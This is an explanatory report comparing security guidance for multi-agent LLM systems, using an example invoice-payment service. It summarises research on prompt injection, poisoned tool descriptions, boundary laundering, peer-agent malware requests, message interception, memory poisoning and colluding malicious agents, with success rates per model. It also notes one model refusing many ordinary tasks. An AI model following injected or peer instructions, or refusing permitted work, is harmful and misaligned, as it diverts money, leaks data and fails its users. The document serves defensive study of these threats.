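# How Security Guidance for Multi-Agent LLM Systems Covers Threats from Design to Operation

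## Multi-agent LLM systems and the guidance written to secure them

A multi-agent LLM system is a group of AI agents that work on a shared task. Each agent uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, and connects it to software through which it can act, such as a database, a mailbox or a bank's payment interface. The agents send one another messages, hand over parts of the work and often read and write shared data. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) reports that companies already use such systems to schedule cloud operations, write and run code and manage financial workflows.

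Attackers can exploit that access. Since 2023, security agencies, standards bodies, companies and volunteer projects have published much advice on preventing this, but the documents only partly overlap. An organisation that follows one of them fully may have no protection against a threat it omits. The organisation may also learn of a safeguard only after the system is in use, when adding it means rebuilding.

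### Agents, tools, memory and authority

A chatbot returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, while an agent takes the next steps itself. *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat catalogue from the volunteer-run Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), identifies three capabilities that typically distinguish an agent: memory, tool use, and planning, in which the model breaks a goal into steps and revises them as results come in.

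A tool is any function the agent can call, such as a web search, a database query or a bank transfer. The model writes the name of the tool and the values to pass to it, and ordinary software executes the call. The result comes back to the model as more text, which it uses to work out the next step. Short-term memory lasts for one task, while long-term memory lasts from one session to the next. Agents that use the same long-term store have a shared memory.

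Many multi-agent systems also have an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides a task among the other agents and combines their results. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, contrasts this arrangement with distributed systems, in which agents from different owners deal with one another over the internet. The set of agents need not stay fixed either. Some agents create sub-agents of their own in the middle of a task, as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* points out. (Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote that guide together.)

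Delegated authority is permission to act on somebody else's behalf. A company delegates authority to an agent by giving it a credential, such as a secret key that its bank's computers accept, and whatever the agent does with the key counts as the company's own act. Authority can also pass from one agent to another. Sotiropoulos describes a coding assistant whose powerful key to a company's code repositories leaks to a weaker agent during a handoff. An attacker can then have a private repository made public or deleted just by sending the weaker agent a well-made request.

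### An example: the invoice service

Suppose a company pays its suppliers through a multi-agent system with five parts.

| Part | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Results from the other agents | Assign subtasks; instruct the payment agent |
| Email agent | Messages and attachments in the accounts mailbox | Extract the supplier, amount and bank details |
| Records agent | Purchase orders and the supplier register | Look up entries, without changing them |
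| Payment agent | Instructions from the orchestrator | Send bank transfers |
| Shared memory | (a store, not an agent) | Hold notes that all four agents can read and write |

On a normal day, a supplier emails an invoice for €4,200. The email agent reads it and writes the amount and the supplier's account number into the shared memory. The orchestrator has the records agent check for a matching purchase order. The records agent finds one, so the orchestrator instructs the payment agent to pay. The payment agent takes the account number from the shared memory and sends the money. Only the payment agent holds a bank credential. In this basic version, no person approves a payment before it goes out, but the accounts staff see a list of payments at the end of the day.

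### What several agents add to the risk

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user or operator. An attacker could add a line to an invoice's attachment telling any model that reads it to record a new bank account for an existing supplier. The attack is possible because agents lack a separation between data and instructions, as OWASP put it in the catalogue.

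A single agent that both read the mail and paid the bills would have a worse form of this problem, because the agent reading a stranger's email could also make payments. Splitting the work is therefore a defence, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separate agents for different functions, with strict boundaries at each handoff. But the agents still have to cooperate, and each way of cooperating offers a way around those boundaries.

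Delegation is one such route. The payment agent receives an instruction from the orchestrator and never sees the email that prompted it, so someone who can only send an email ends up using the payment agent's permissions. Security engineers call this a confused deputy. The six agencies illustrate it with a procurement agent that has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. Adding a human approver gives limited protection. Nguyen and colleagues describe approval screens that show the first agent's general intent, while the same button also approves a second agent's calls to payment interfaces and a third agent's changes to financial databases.

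Messages between agents are another source of risk. In its summary of the agencies' guide, the law firm Reed Smith explains that a compromised agent with few permissions can affect one with many, because the second takes the first one's output as its input. Attackers can also forge, alter or replay messages if the agents do not authenticate them. But authentication proves only who sent a message, so if the email agent has accepted a false bank account, it will still pass the account on under its own genuine identity.

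Shared memory can delay the effects of an attack. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker writes incorrect refund policies into the shared memory of a customer service application, and other agents then apply them. In the invoice service, a false account number that enters the memory on Monday could divert the payment of a genuine invoice on Friday. Errors can also spread without an attacker. OWASP describes one agent misjudging a suspicious transaction as legitimate and the agents after it building on the error. These failures are hard to reproduce because of non-determinism, which means that the same input can lead to different actions on different runs.

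Security guidance differs on how new the risks of multi-agent systems are. Nguyen and colleagues argue that these systems have qualitatively different vulnerabilities, because most existing frameworks assume predictable control flow, clear trust boundaries, no memory between runs and recognisable hostile input. The six agencies treat AI systems as fundamentally IT systems, to which established principles such as least privilege (giving each part only the permissions it needs) still apply. OWASP takes a position between these two. Most of the threats it lists occur with one agent and get worse with several, and a few occur only with several agents.

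The disagreement affects what counts as guidance on these systems. If the agencies are right, a general security document can cover much of the security these systems need without mentioning agents. The invoice service partly supports each side. A spending limit at the bank holds whatever the agents do, and banks had spending limits long before LLMs. But ordinary access control will not stop a payment agent that uses its valid permission to act on a false note.

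### Four kinds of guidance document

A *threat catalogue* names and describes possible attacks and failures. OWASP's *Agentic AI*, for example, lists 17 numbered threats, from memory poisoning to supply chain compromise.

A *control list* instead starts with the measures that prevent, detect or limit threats. The *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, began with 243 control objectives, each stating what a safeguard should achieve. According to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), version 1.1 has 247 objectives in 18 domains and a 320-item questionnaire for checking whether an organisation meets them. Many of the objectives concern data centres, encryption keys and other matters that have little to do with models.

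A *governance framework* covers who in an organisation is responsible for risk, how staff assess it, and how managers decide which risks to accept. The best-known example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

A *lifecycle guide* arranges advice by the stage at which people need it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* has a chapter for each of four stages, and each chapter opens with a note on whether it is mainly for developers, vendors or operators. The guide contains over 100 recommendations, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*.

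In practice, these kinds of document overlap. OWASP's catalogue lists mitigations beside every threat, the Cloud Security Alliance tags its controls with threats and lifecycle stages, and the agencies' guide begins with a long account of risks. They differ in the unit each is organised around, which matters when comparing documents of different kinds. In Bregkou's comparison, 110 of the 247 control objectives (45%) have no counterpart in NIST's framework or its companion on generative AI, while 5 (2%) have none in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Bregkou calls the NIST gap intentional, since NIST wrote "risk frameworks, not control catalogs" and leaves infrastructure security to other publications.

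That is a fair defence of NIST, though a company that relied on the framework alone would still lack the 110 controls. The comparison is also limited because the Cloud Security Alliance used its own list as the standard, so it cannot show what that list is missing.

### Four phases of a system's life

In the design phase, people settle the architecture and the permissions. For the invoice service, this means deciding how many agents there are, which holds the bank credential and which may write to the shared memory. Development covers building and testing, including attacks by the company's own testers. Deployment is the release into use, when somebody connects the real mailbox and bank account. Operation covers running the system after release, monitoring it and repairing it, for example by tracing a false account number and restoring the memory from an earlier copy.

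The agencies' guide uses the same four phases, while other documents divide the system's life cycle differently. Different people also tend to be responsible for different phases. A company that buys its invoice service ready-made controls the last two phases directly but can only question the vendor about the first two.

### Three questions to keep apart

Readers can easily make the mistake of assuming that a document prescribes a control against a threat because it names the threat, or that a control works because the document prescribes it.

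OWASP's entry on memory poisoning, for example, prescribes several controls, including checking content before it enters the memory and rolling the memory back when something looks wrong. The entry contains no measurement of how often the content check would catch a false but plausible account number, which the owner of the invoice service would most like to know.

It is sometimes unclear whether a recommended control is available. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code, which is known as attestation. A few months earlier, OWASP had written that mechanisms of this kind did not yet exist for LLMs. Both may be right, since verifying the program around a model is a different task from verifying the model. But a reader who marks attestation as covered because the agencies recommend it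 has answered only the second question, not the third.

The agencies write that reliable validation of agents is "nearly impossible" because the results of current tests can change with small changes in wording, and the tests capture only some of the conditions of actual use. They advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An invoice service that sends money without anyone's approval hardly fits that description, no matter how many of the recommended controls it has.

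Comparisons between documents address the first two questions. Nguyen and colleagues scored sixteen frameworks against 193 threats. Such scores measure coverage, the share of listed threats for which a document gives at least moderate guidance, so a document could reach 100% even if its controls fail.

### The main documents by date

The earliest documents concern AI systems in general, and guidance written for agents begins to appear in 2025. In February, Huang's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025) set out MAESTRO, a method for finding threats in systems of agents. In April, OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applied the organisation's threat catalogue to systems with several agents. OWASP released a guide for builders in July, which Infosecurity Magazine covered in *OWASP Launches Agentic AI Security Guidance*. In December, OWASP (2025) published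 a ranked list of ten risks, compiled with more than 100 contributors.

The six agencies' joint guide came later. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced it on 30 April 2026 and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) on 1 May, which is why both dates circulate. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the ten incident practices of October 2026 have a narrower audience of developers of the most advanced models, whose agents may escape their controls during training or evaluation. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026) is the most recent guide and covers both single-agent and multi-agent systems.

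Any comparison of these documents ages quickly. Nguyen and colleagues published theirs in March 2026, before the last four entries in the table existed.

| Date | Document | Publisher | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Governance framework |
| 2023 | Guidelines for Secure AI System Development | UK National Cyber Security Centre, with partners | Lifecycle guide |
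| April 2024 | Deploying AI Systems Securely | US National Security Agency, with partners | Lifecycle guide (deployment) |
| February 2025 | MAESTRO | Huang, Cloud Security Alliance | Threat catalogue (with method) |
| April 2025 | Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide v1.0 | OWASP | Threat catalogue (applied) |
| July 2025 | AI Controls Matrix | Cloud Security Alliance | Control list |
| July 2025 | Securing Agentic Applications Guide v1.0 | OWASP | Lifecycle guide |
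| December 2025 | Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations v1.1 | OWASP | Threat catalogue |
| December 2025 | Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP | Threat catalogue |
| April/May 2026 | Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services | Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies | Lifecycle guide |
| Mid-2026 | AI Controls Matrix v1.1 | Cloud Security Alliance | Control list |
| October 2026 | Practices for AI training and evaluation incidents | NIST, NSA and CISA | Lifecycle guide (incidents) |
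| November 2026 | Securing Agentic Applications V2 | OWASP | Lifecycle guide |

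## How tool misuse and inter-agent manipulation work

Tool misuse means that an agent makes harmful use of a tool it is allowed to use, usually because someone has manipulated its instructions or input. Inter-agent manipulation means changing one agent's behaviour through another agent's messages, identity claims or shared data. In a multi-agent system, the two are often part of the same attack, in which the attacker manipulates one agent in order to misuse a tool that only another agent can access.

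### A harmful call with valid permissions

Suppose the email agent in the invoice service obeys a hidden line in an attachment and records the attacker's bank account as a real supplier's. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this error attribution confusion, because the agent mistakes an instruction in the data for one from its user. The rest of the process then runs normally, and the payment agent calls the bank's transfer tool with the attacker's account number.

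No software flaw is involved. The bank receives a valid credential and a correctly formatted request, and every agent has stayed within its permissions.

An attacker may not need a hidden instruction. If a forged invoice prints the wrong account number, a filter for hidden commands will find nothing. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* treats this as a separate failure, in which data from one tool call ends up in the values of another call where it doesn't belong.

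A filter on the system's final answer comes too late in both cases. The service sends the money in the middle of the task, and its closing message, that it has paid an invoice for €4,200, is true and looks harmless. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, using malware instead of a bank transfer. With their most effective prompts, the agents completed the user's legitimate task every time, so the user saw a normal answer while the attack ran.

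Newer models resist many injected instructions, but less so when the attacker's goal is close to the real task. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested seven models as single agents. Attacks with a fixed goal succeeded on the first attempt in 0.0% to 2.2% of cases. Attacks that steered the agent towards a wrong result close to the one the user wanted succeeded in 3.4% (Claude Opus 5) to 16.4% (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash). For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 0.8% with a fixed goal and 13.7% with steering, which rose to 32.4% within three attempts. Changing the account number in an otherwise correct payment is much closer to the second kind of attack.

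### Poisoned tool descriptions

Every tool comes with a plain-language description, which the model reads to choose a tool and fill in the values for a call. Many agents get these descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. According to *MCP-38* (2026), an attacker can hide instructions in a description that make the model choose the attacker's tool over others, ignore safety rules or put particular values into a call. If the company connected an outside currency converter to the payment agent, the converter's description could affect how the agent fills in a bank transfer, even if the tool converted currencies correctly.

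Inspecting a tool's description before installation helps only until the provider changes the text. The provider can do this because, as *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out, MCP does not tie a tool to a fixed version of its description.

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) tested 18 models in 12 frameworks for building agents, using 45 attack scenarios and real tool calls. Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded, but the successes varied in severity. In 64.9% of them, the evidence showed that the agent issued the attacker's call, in 23.0% that it contacted the attacker's server, and in 12.1% that a secret leaked. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the text as a prompt injection and still made the call, so a warning in a model's output does not mean that the model has stopped. An audit of the code found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning in any of the 12 frameworks.

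More capable models were often easier to exploit in MCPTox, an earlier benchmark that *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) summarises, with 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real MCP servers. One plausible reason is that models that are better at following instructions are also more likely to follow an attacker's instructions.

### How data becomes an instruction

In the invoice service, one agent supplies the account number and another uses it. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same arrangement, in which a payment agent accepts another agent's analysis as expert knowledge and cannot check where it came from. The problem gets worse when the first agent's output reaches the second as part of a request, because the second agent then treats that output as if its user had written it.

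*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can happen even when every agent has a strong defence. The defence was CaMeL, which splits an agent's work between two models. One plans the tool calls without seeing any outside data, and the other reads the data but cannot call tools. Text in an email or database therefore cannot add a step to that agent's plan.

The team built a system of three such agents on GPT-5.2 and planted an instruction in its database of job applicants. They then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants over Slack, a workplace messaging service. The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their original plans, but the orchestrator pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and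 added an email that sent the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

They also prove that the weakness is general in systems where agents call other agents as tools. The proof assumes that some user request can make an agent call a tool and use the result in a later call. An agent whose tool returns untrusted data can pass that data to an agent below it inside an instruction, or return it to an agent above it, which can put it into a second request. Either way, untrusted data can shape some agent's plan, so protecting each agent separately does not protect the system.

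The proposed remedy sends instructions and data through separate channels, and software prevents the sending agent from mixing them. In the invoice service, this would stop an email from adding a second transfer to the payment agent's plan. It would not by itself stop a false account number from passing through the data channel into a transfer already in the plan. Preventing that requires a further rule about which values a transfer may use, and the experiments ran without such rules.

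The same work includes some of the best evidence on newer models. It split the tasks of AgentDojo, an established prompt-injection benchmark, among an orchestrator and several specialised agents, and ran each model on 949 tasks with injections.

| Model | Attack success, no added defence | Attack success, CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
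| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All the attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL used boundary laundering, and separate channels reduced the success rate to zero for every model. The low figures for the newest models may overstate their resistance to attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attacks adapted to a particular model may succeed more often than the benchmark's fixed ones. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks when no attack was present, so general caution may account for part of its result.

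### Requests from a peer agent

An agent may also follow a request from another agent that it would refuse from a person or a document. Lupinacci and colleagues tested 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open Llama and Qwen models. They counted a model as vulnerable if it ran malware that gave the attacker remote access to the computer. They reported that 41.2% of the models were vulnerable to direct injection, 52.9% to poisoned documents and 82.4% to requests from a peer agent.

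In the direct test, the agent received the text of an infected document and had to judge whether the text contained anything malicious before running it. In the second test, the agent retrieved a document with the command hidden in white text on a white background. In the third, one agent read the infected document and passed the request to another agent with access to the computer's command line. A revised version of the paper covers 18 models, with six prompts per model in each test.

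| How the command arrived | Vulnerable models, first version | Vulnerable models, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 7 of 17 | 17 of 18 |
| Poisoned document | 9 of 17 | 15 of 18 |
| Request from a peer agent | 14 of 17 | 18 of 18 |

The first version's tables disagree on whether the first figure is seven or six. Persistence seems to matter a great deal, since Claude 4 Sonnet resisted all three attacks in the first version but complied with the peer request in the revised one. Direct injection also overtook poisoned documents in the revised version, though peer requests remain the most successful of the three routes. Their lead is hard to attribute to trust alone, because the model in the direct test was asked to look for malicious content, while the second agent in the peer test was told that other agents would call on it to complete operations.

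The second agent's tools also made a large difference. Lupinacci and colleagues repeated the peer test on three models, giving the second agent a tool that could only check whether a network address responds. All three models passed along the address but dropped the malicious command. The attack worked on all three when the tool was a file search that could also start other programs. A narrow tool therefore hinders an attacker only if its function is harmless. A transfer tool cannot install malware, but it can send money to any account it is given, which is all the attacker of the invoice service wants.

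Other experiments from 2026 test trust on newer models, although they do not repeat this one. *Under the Influence* (2026) found that a malicious adviser could sway six frontier models in three simulated work settings. The models followed the bad advice even though they could judge the adviser's intentions accurately when asked. In *The Long Con on the Web* (2026), a fraudulent website gave a coding agent correct help before attacking it. Across 56 scenarios, the attack success rate against OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 25.0% without earlier help to 85.7% after repeated help. The experiment used a website, but an outside supplier's agent could build up the same trust by answering correctly for months.

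Having a second agent check the first offers less protection than it seems to. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack that injects instructions into both agents, so that one makes a malicious recommendation with high confidence and the other confirms whatever it receives.

Direct comparisons between single-agent and multi-agent attacks are few, and their results are mixed. In a test system of six agents, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) measured success rates of 19% for direct injection, 31% for attacks through messages between agents and 28% for attacks through the orchestrator. One message attack uses a verbose reply to push the receiving agent's own instructions out of its model's context window. But *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) found that most attempts to extract a secret from a group chat of agents failed. When one agent did reveal it, the other two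 did not repeat it. In a system with a coordinating agent, a single prompt failed in all five trials, but repeating it up to 15 times worked in three of five. These samples are too small to be conclusive, but they suggest that adding agents does not automatically make an attack easier.

### Intercepted messages and false identities

An attacker who controls the connection between agents does not have to compromise any of them. He, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack, called Agent-in-the-Middle, in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*. The attacker could read and change only the messages addressed to one agent, and did not know how the system connected its agents or which models they used. The attacker's LLM read each message and wrote an instruction for the targeted agent. After every exchange, the LLM assessed how far its last instruction had advanced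 the attacker's goal and revised the instruction.

All the agents ran on GPT-4o, in small groups built with two common frameworks. The attacks aimed either to make the system refuse its task or to insert a chosen error, and they succeeded in 40.7% to 99.3% of cases, depending on the task and how the agents were arranged. With one framework, attacks that altered the answers to biology questions succeeded 93.1% of the time when three agents formed a chain, and 40.7% when the agents formed a tree and could discuss answers. The invoice service is closer to the chain, since each agent mostly relies on what the previous one passed along. On programming tasks, inserting a harmful extra function succeeded at least 73.1% of the time. He et al. suggest that other agents accepted the function more easily because the program still performed its task.

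Encrypting each connection does not remove this threat if messages pass through intermediaries, because an intermediary that decrypts a message can change it before sending it on. *MIRROR* (2026) notes that digital signatures from the sending agent would address the problem, but would require managing secret keys inside software that is prone to leaking the data it holds.

False identity is a simpler attack. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that agents often recognise one another by role descriptions and the course of the conversation. An attacker can imitate both. If the payment agent accepts any message that sounds like the orchestrator, a sentence copied from an email may be enough to deceive it.

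### Poisoned memory and the spread of an attack

A malicious entry in memory can survive even after an agent has spotted it. In one test in *Bad Memory* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a planted rule that promoted a brand and refused to act on it, but left it for the user to delete, so the rule remained in place for later sessions. In the invoice service, an email agent might likewise ignore a suspicious note about a supplier's account but leave it in memory, where the payment agent could find it later.

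Deleting the original note may not be enough either. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tested five memory systems for agents and found traces of the poison beyond the original entries in all five. Memory systems often summarise and link what they store, so one false entry can lead to others. This processing can also make poison harder to insert. In a system called Mem0, only 60.75% of attempts succeeded, possibly because an LLM first extracts facts from each session and loses some details.

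An attack can also spread through normal conversation between agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes how a compromised agent includes the attack in its ordinary output and each agent it compromises does the same, so the attacker never needs access to the channels between them. In a simulation described in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), a single manipulated image led to the compromise of one million agents. These were all copies of one older model, LLaVA-1.5, chatting in random pairs. Agents in a company's system have different roles and fixed partners, so the attack may not spread at the same speed there.

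*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) gives a smaller example of the process on a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash. Six agents had to choose a tool for sending a text message, and one worked for the attacker. This agent argued that the tool with the obvious name was a decoy and that the real messaging tool was one with a pet-food name. The agent at the centre of the network was the first honest agent to adopt the wrong answer.

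### When some of the agents are malicious

A common proposal is to give the same subtask to several agents and combine their answers, so that one bad agent cannot decide the outcome. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) of Duke University tested this approach in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*. They built systems in which a manager agent divides a task into subtasks and delegates each to a group of ten agents with the same role. An aggregation rule then combines the group's answers into one. They created 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news, and made two agents in one of the four groups malicious. The agents ran on a random mix of six models, including three versions of GPT-5.6.

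The response manipulation attack (ReMA) tests malicious answers before submitting them. An LLM drafts several sets of answers, and the attacker runs them through a copy of the manager agent. A second LLM scores the results and explains what went wrong. The attacker keeps the two best sets, writes four variations of each and repeats the process for up to 15 rounds. If the attacker cannot see the honest agents' answers, the method generates substitutes. If the attacker does not know the aggregation rule or the manager's model, it tests the answers against several possible rules or models.

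Wang and colleagues tested ReMA against five existing rules. One has an LLM summarise all the answers, and another does the same after discarding answers that look like prompt injections. The other three choose the highest-scoring answer, using scores from the answering agent's stated confidence, a trained estimator or a panel of LLM judges. When the attacker knew the honest answers, the rule and the manager's model, ReMA caused a wrong result on every task in at least one category. Without any of this knowledge, it still produced a wrong answer in 61% of the news tasks under the summarising rule, and the attacker's chosen answer in 49%. ReMA's rehearsal matters. The Agent-in-the-Middle method, which the researchers adapted for comparison, succeeded in at most 29% of tasks in any category against the rule that discards suspected injections.

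The proposed rule, SecMAS, relies on honest answers resembling one another. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how similar each pair is. If at most f of the m agents are malicious, each answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the m − f − 2 answers closest to it, and the rule selects the answer with the highest score. With ten agents and two malicious ones, each answer is scored against its six closest neighbours. Two colluding agents can provide each other with only one, so a false answer must also resemble five honest ones to score well.

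Under SecMAS, ReMA's success rate stayed at or below 0.02 in the main tests, even when the attacker knew the rule and optimised against it. Without an attack, answer quality was about the same as under the other rules. The defence failed when the operator set f to one but two agents were malicious, so Wang and colleagues recommend a cautious setting of m/2 − 1, which is four when there are ten agents.

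SecMAS also has a mathematical guarantee, which assumes that honest answers cluster around the correct one with a spread of σ. For any margin ε, the selected answer's similarity to the correct answer exceeds 1 − C²ε with a probability greater than 1 − m·exp(−ε²/2σ²), where C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2)/(m − 2f − 1)). The formula requires m > 2f + 1, which is the honest-majority condition.

Even a small margin can make the theorem's guarantee very weak. For ten agents with two malicious ones, C² is about 10.2, so a margin of 0.1 reduces the guaranteed similarity to roughly zero, on a scale where 1 means identical. In the experiments, final answers without any attack had an average similarity of about 0.78 to the correct answer. The measured results are therefore better evidence for SecMAS than the theorem is, but they are limited because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the tasks and reference answers, ran the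 attack and judged its success.

The invoice service has only one agent per role, so it could not use SecMAS as it stands. In the Duke tests, ReMA succeeded every time when the attacked group had only one agent. Adding nine more email agents would help if an attacker took over two of them, but not against a forged invoice, because all ten would read the same false account number and agree on it.

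## Choosing a list of threats to check against

A coverage check compares guidance with a list of threats, so a threat missing from the list cannot show up as a gap. Whoever makes the list must decide what counts as part of the system, which catalogues to use, which entries describe the same threat, and how finely to divide those that remain.

### Where the system ends

The invoice service's boundary clearly includes the agents, the shared memory, the messages and the tools. It is less clear whether it also includes the provider's hardware that runs the models, the bank's own fraud checks, or the accounts staff who read a list of payments at the end of the day. If the company counts the staff as part of the system, attacks that mislead them belong on the list. If it leaves out the provider's hardware, it should record that decision, because a later reader may otherwise assume that the check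 covered it.

OWASP's taxonomy of December 2025 covers only threats that are new with agents or take a different form with them. For the rest, OWASP refers readers to six other lists, including its own for web and LLM applications. A company that checks only the taxonomy's 17 threats therefore leaves out ordinary attacks on its mail server. The taxonomy is also unclear about whether it covers supply chain risks. In the discussion in version 1.1, OWASP still explains that these risks need no new entry because the LLM list covers them, but the table that follows includes Supply Chain Compromise as threat 17.

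### Six ways of arranging threats

OWASP's taxonomy numbers its threats T1 to T17 and sorts them under six questions about the system: whether the agent works out its own steps, whether it relies on stored memory, whether it acts through tools, whether the system depends on authentication, whether it needs people in order to work, and whether several agents interact. Each "yes" adds one to six threats, and each threat comes with two to six attack scenarios.

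The questions shorten the list quickly, but a "no" can remove a relevant threat. The basic invoice service has no human approver, so its owner might answer "no" to the question about people. That would drop the branch containing an OWASP scenario in which hidden instructions make an AI assistant replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and a trusting employee sends the money. The invoice service is open to the same fraud even though no employee is involved. It is safer to read the scenarios before dropping a branch.

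The Top 10 for Agentic Applications has fewer and broader entries, in ranked order. OWASP (2025) had a review board for it with members from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft and Amazon, among others. The entries cover:

- ASI01: hijacking of an agent's goals
- ASI02: misuse of tools
- ASI03: abuse of identities and permissions
- ASI04: weaknesses in the supply chain
- ASI05: code that runs unexpectedly
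- ASI06: poisoned memory or context
- ASI07: insecure messages between agents
- ASI08: cascading failures
- ASI09: exploitation of people's trust in agents
- ASI10: agents that go rogue

ASI08 is broader than its closest match in the taxonomy, T5 (Cascading Hallucination Attacks), which concerns false information. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines ASI08 as any error in one agent that spreads through connected workflows.

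OWASP's multi-agent guide uses MAESTRO, which starts from the architecture. Huang divides a system into seven layers:

1. Foundation models
2. Data operations
3. Agent frameworks
4. Deployment and infrastructure
5. Evaluation and observability
6. Security and compliance, which cuts across the others
7. The agent ecosystem, where agents deal with users and one another

The analyst lists the threats in each layer and then looks for threats that cross layers. This draws attention to parts of the system that people forget. Layer 5, for instance, includes false data fed to monitoring tools, which in the invoice service could mean tampering with the evening list of payments. The threats are spread unevenly, though, and Layer 7 alone has 13, from tool misuse to the manipulation of agents' prices. OWASP recommends that practitioners consider MAESTRO but did not build its own taxonomy on it, partly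 because a formal method can deter newcomers.

MITRE ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, organises threats from the attacker's point of view. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a matrix of tactics and techniques, modelled on MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer networks. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at some stage, such as getting data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Because ATLAS relies on documented attacks, its entries have a firmer basis, but it is slower to cover attacks that nobody has yet reported.

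The framework that Chang and colleagues built for Cisco also starts from the attacker's aims. It has 19 objectives, divided into 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. It leaves out a fourth level, exact procedures, because they change too fast to list. The framework covers much more than agents. Of the 112 subtechniques, 25 are kinds of harmful content, such as profanity and animal abuse, which matter to a public chatbot but hardly to a payment service. Citing entries by both name and number avoids confusion, because the main text and the appendix give technique 1.3 different names.

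Chang and colleagues also compare their framework with others on seven dimensions. They give their own a "yes" on all seven and ATLAS a "no" on multi-agent systems and tools. Nguyen and colleagues nonetheless score the spring 2025 release of ATLAS highest of sixteen frameworks on the exploitation of trust between agents. The two teams asked different questions, and neither comparison covers what MITRE has added since. Anyone checking coverage should therefore record which release they used.

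The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort risks into five categories:

- *Privilege* covers excessive permissions and stolen or false identities.
- *Design and configuration* covers insecure choices made during setup, such as checking permissions only once at startup.
- *Behaviour* includes misread goals, deception and manipulation by attackers.
- *Structural* risks come from the connections among agents, tools and outside components.
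- *Accountability* concerns actions that people cannot trace or explain.

These categories overlap. In one of the agencies' examples, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agencies call this a behaviour risk, but the agent can delete the logs only because it has write access across the file system, which is a privilege problem. The agencies recommend OWASP's work and ATLAS for threat modelling, so they probably did not intend the five categories as a checklist.

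The table shows where three threats belong in each catalogue.

| Catalogue | Tool misuse | Forged message between agents | Cascading failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP taxonomy | T2, Tool Misuse | T12, Agent Communication Poisoning; also T9 (false identity) and T16 (protocol abuse) | T5 for false information; T4 for overload |
| OWASP Top 10 | ASI02 | ASI07 | ASI08 |
| MAESTRO and OWASP's multi-agent guide | Layer 7, agent tool misuse | Layer 7, agent impersonation | Across layers; the guide includes cascading trust failure |
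| MITRE ATLAS | Depends on the attacker's tactic | Depends on the attacker's tactic | Only as a result of an attack |
| Cisco framework | 12.1, Tool Exploitation | 3.1.2, Trusted Agent Spoofing; also objective 4, Communication Compromise | No entry of that name |
| Six agencies | Structural (tool use); also privilege and behaviour | Structural (communication); also privilege (impersonation) | Structural (orchestration and resources) |

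Cascading failure fits worst in the two catalogues that start from the attacker, probably because a cascade can begin with an honest mistake. A company that used only one of those catalogues could overlook a misread invoice total that every later agent accepts.

### Merging entries and setting the level of detail

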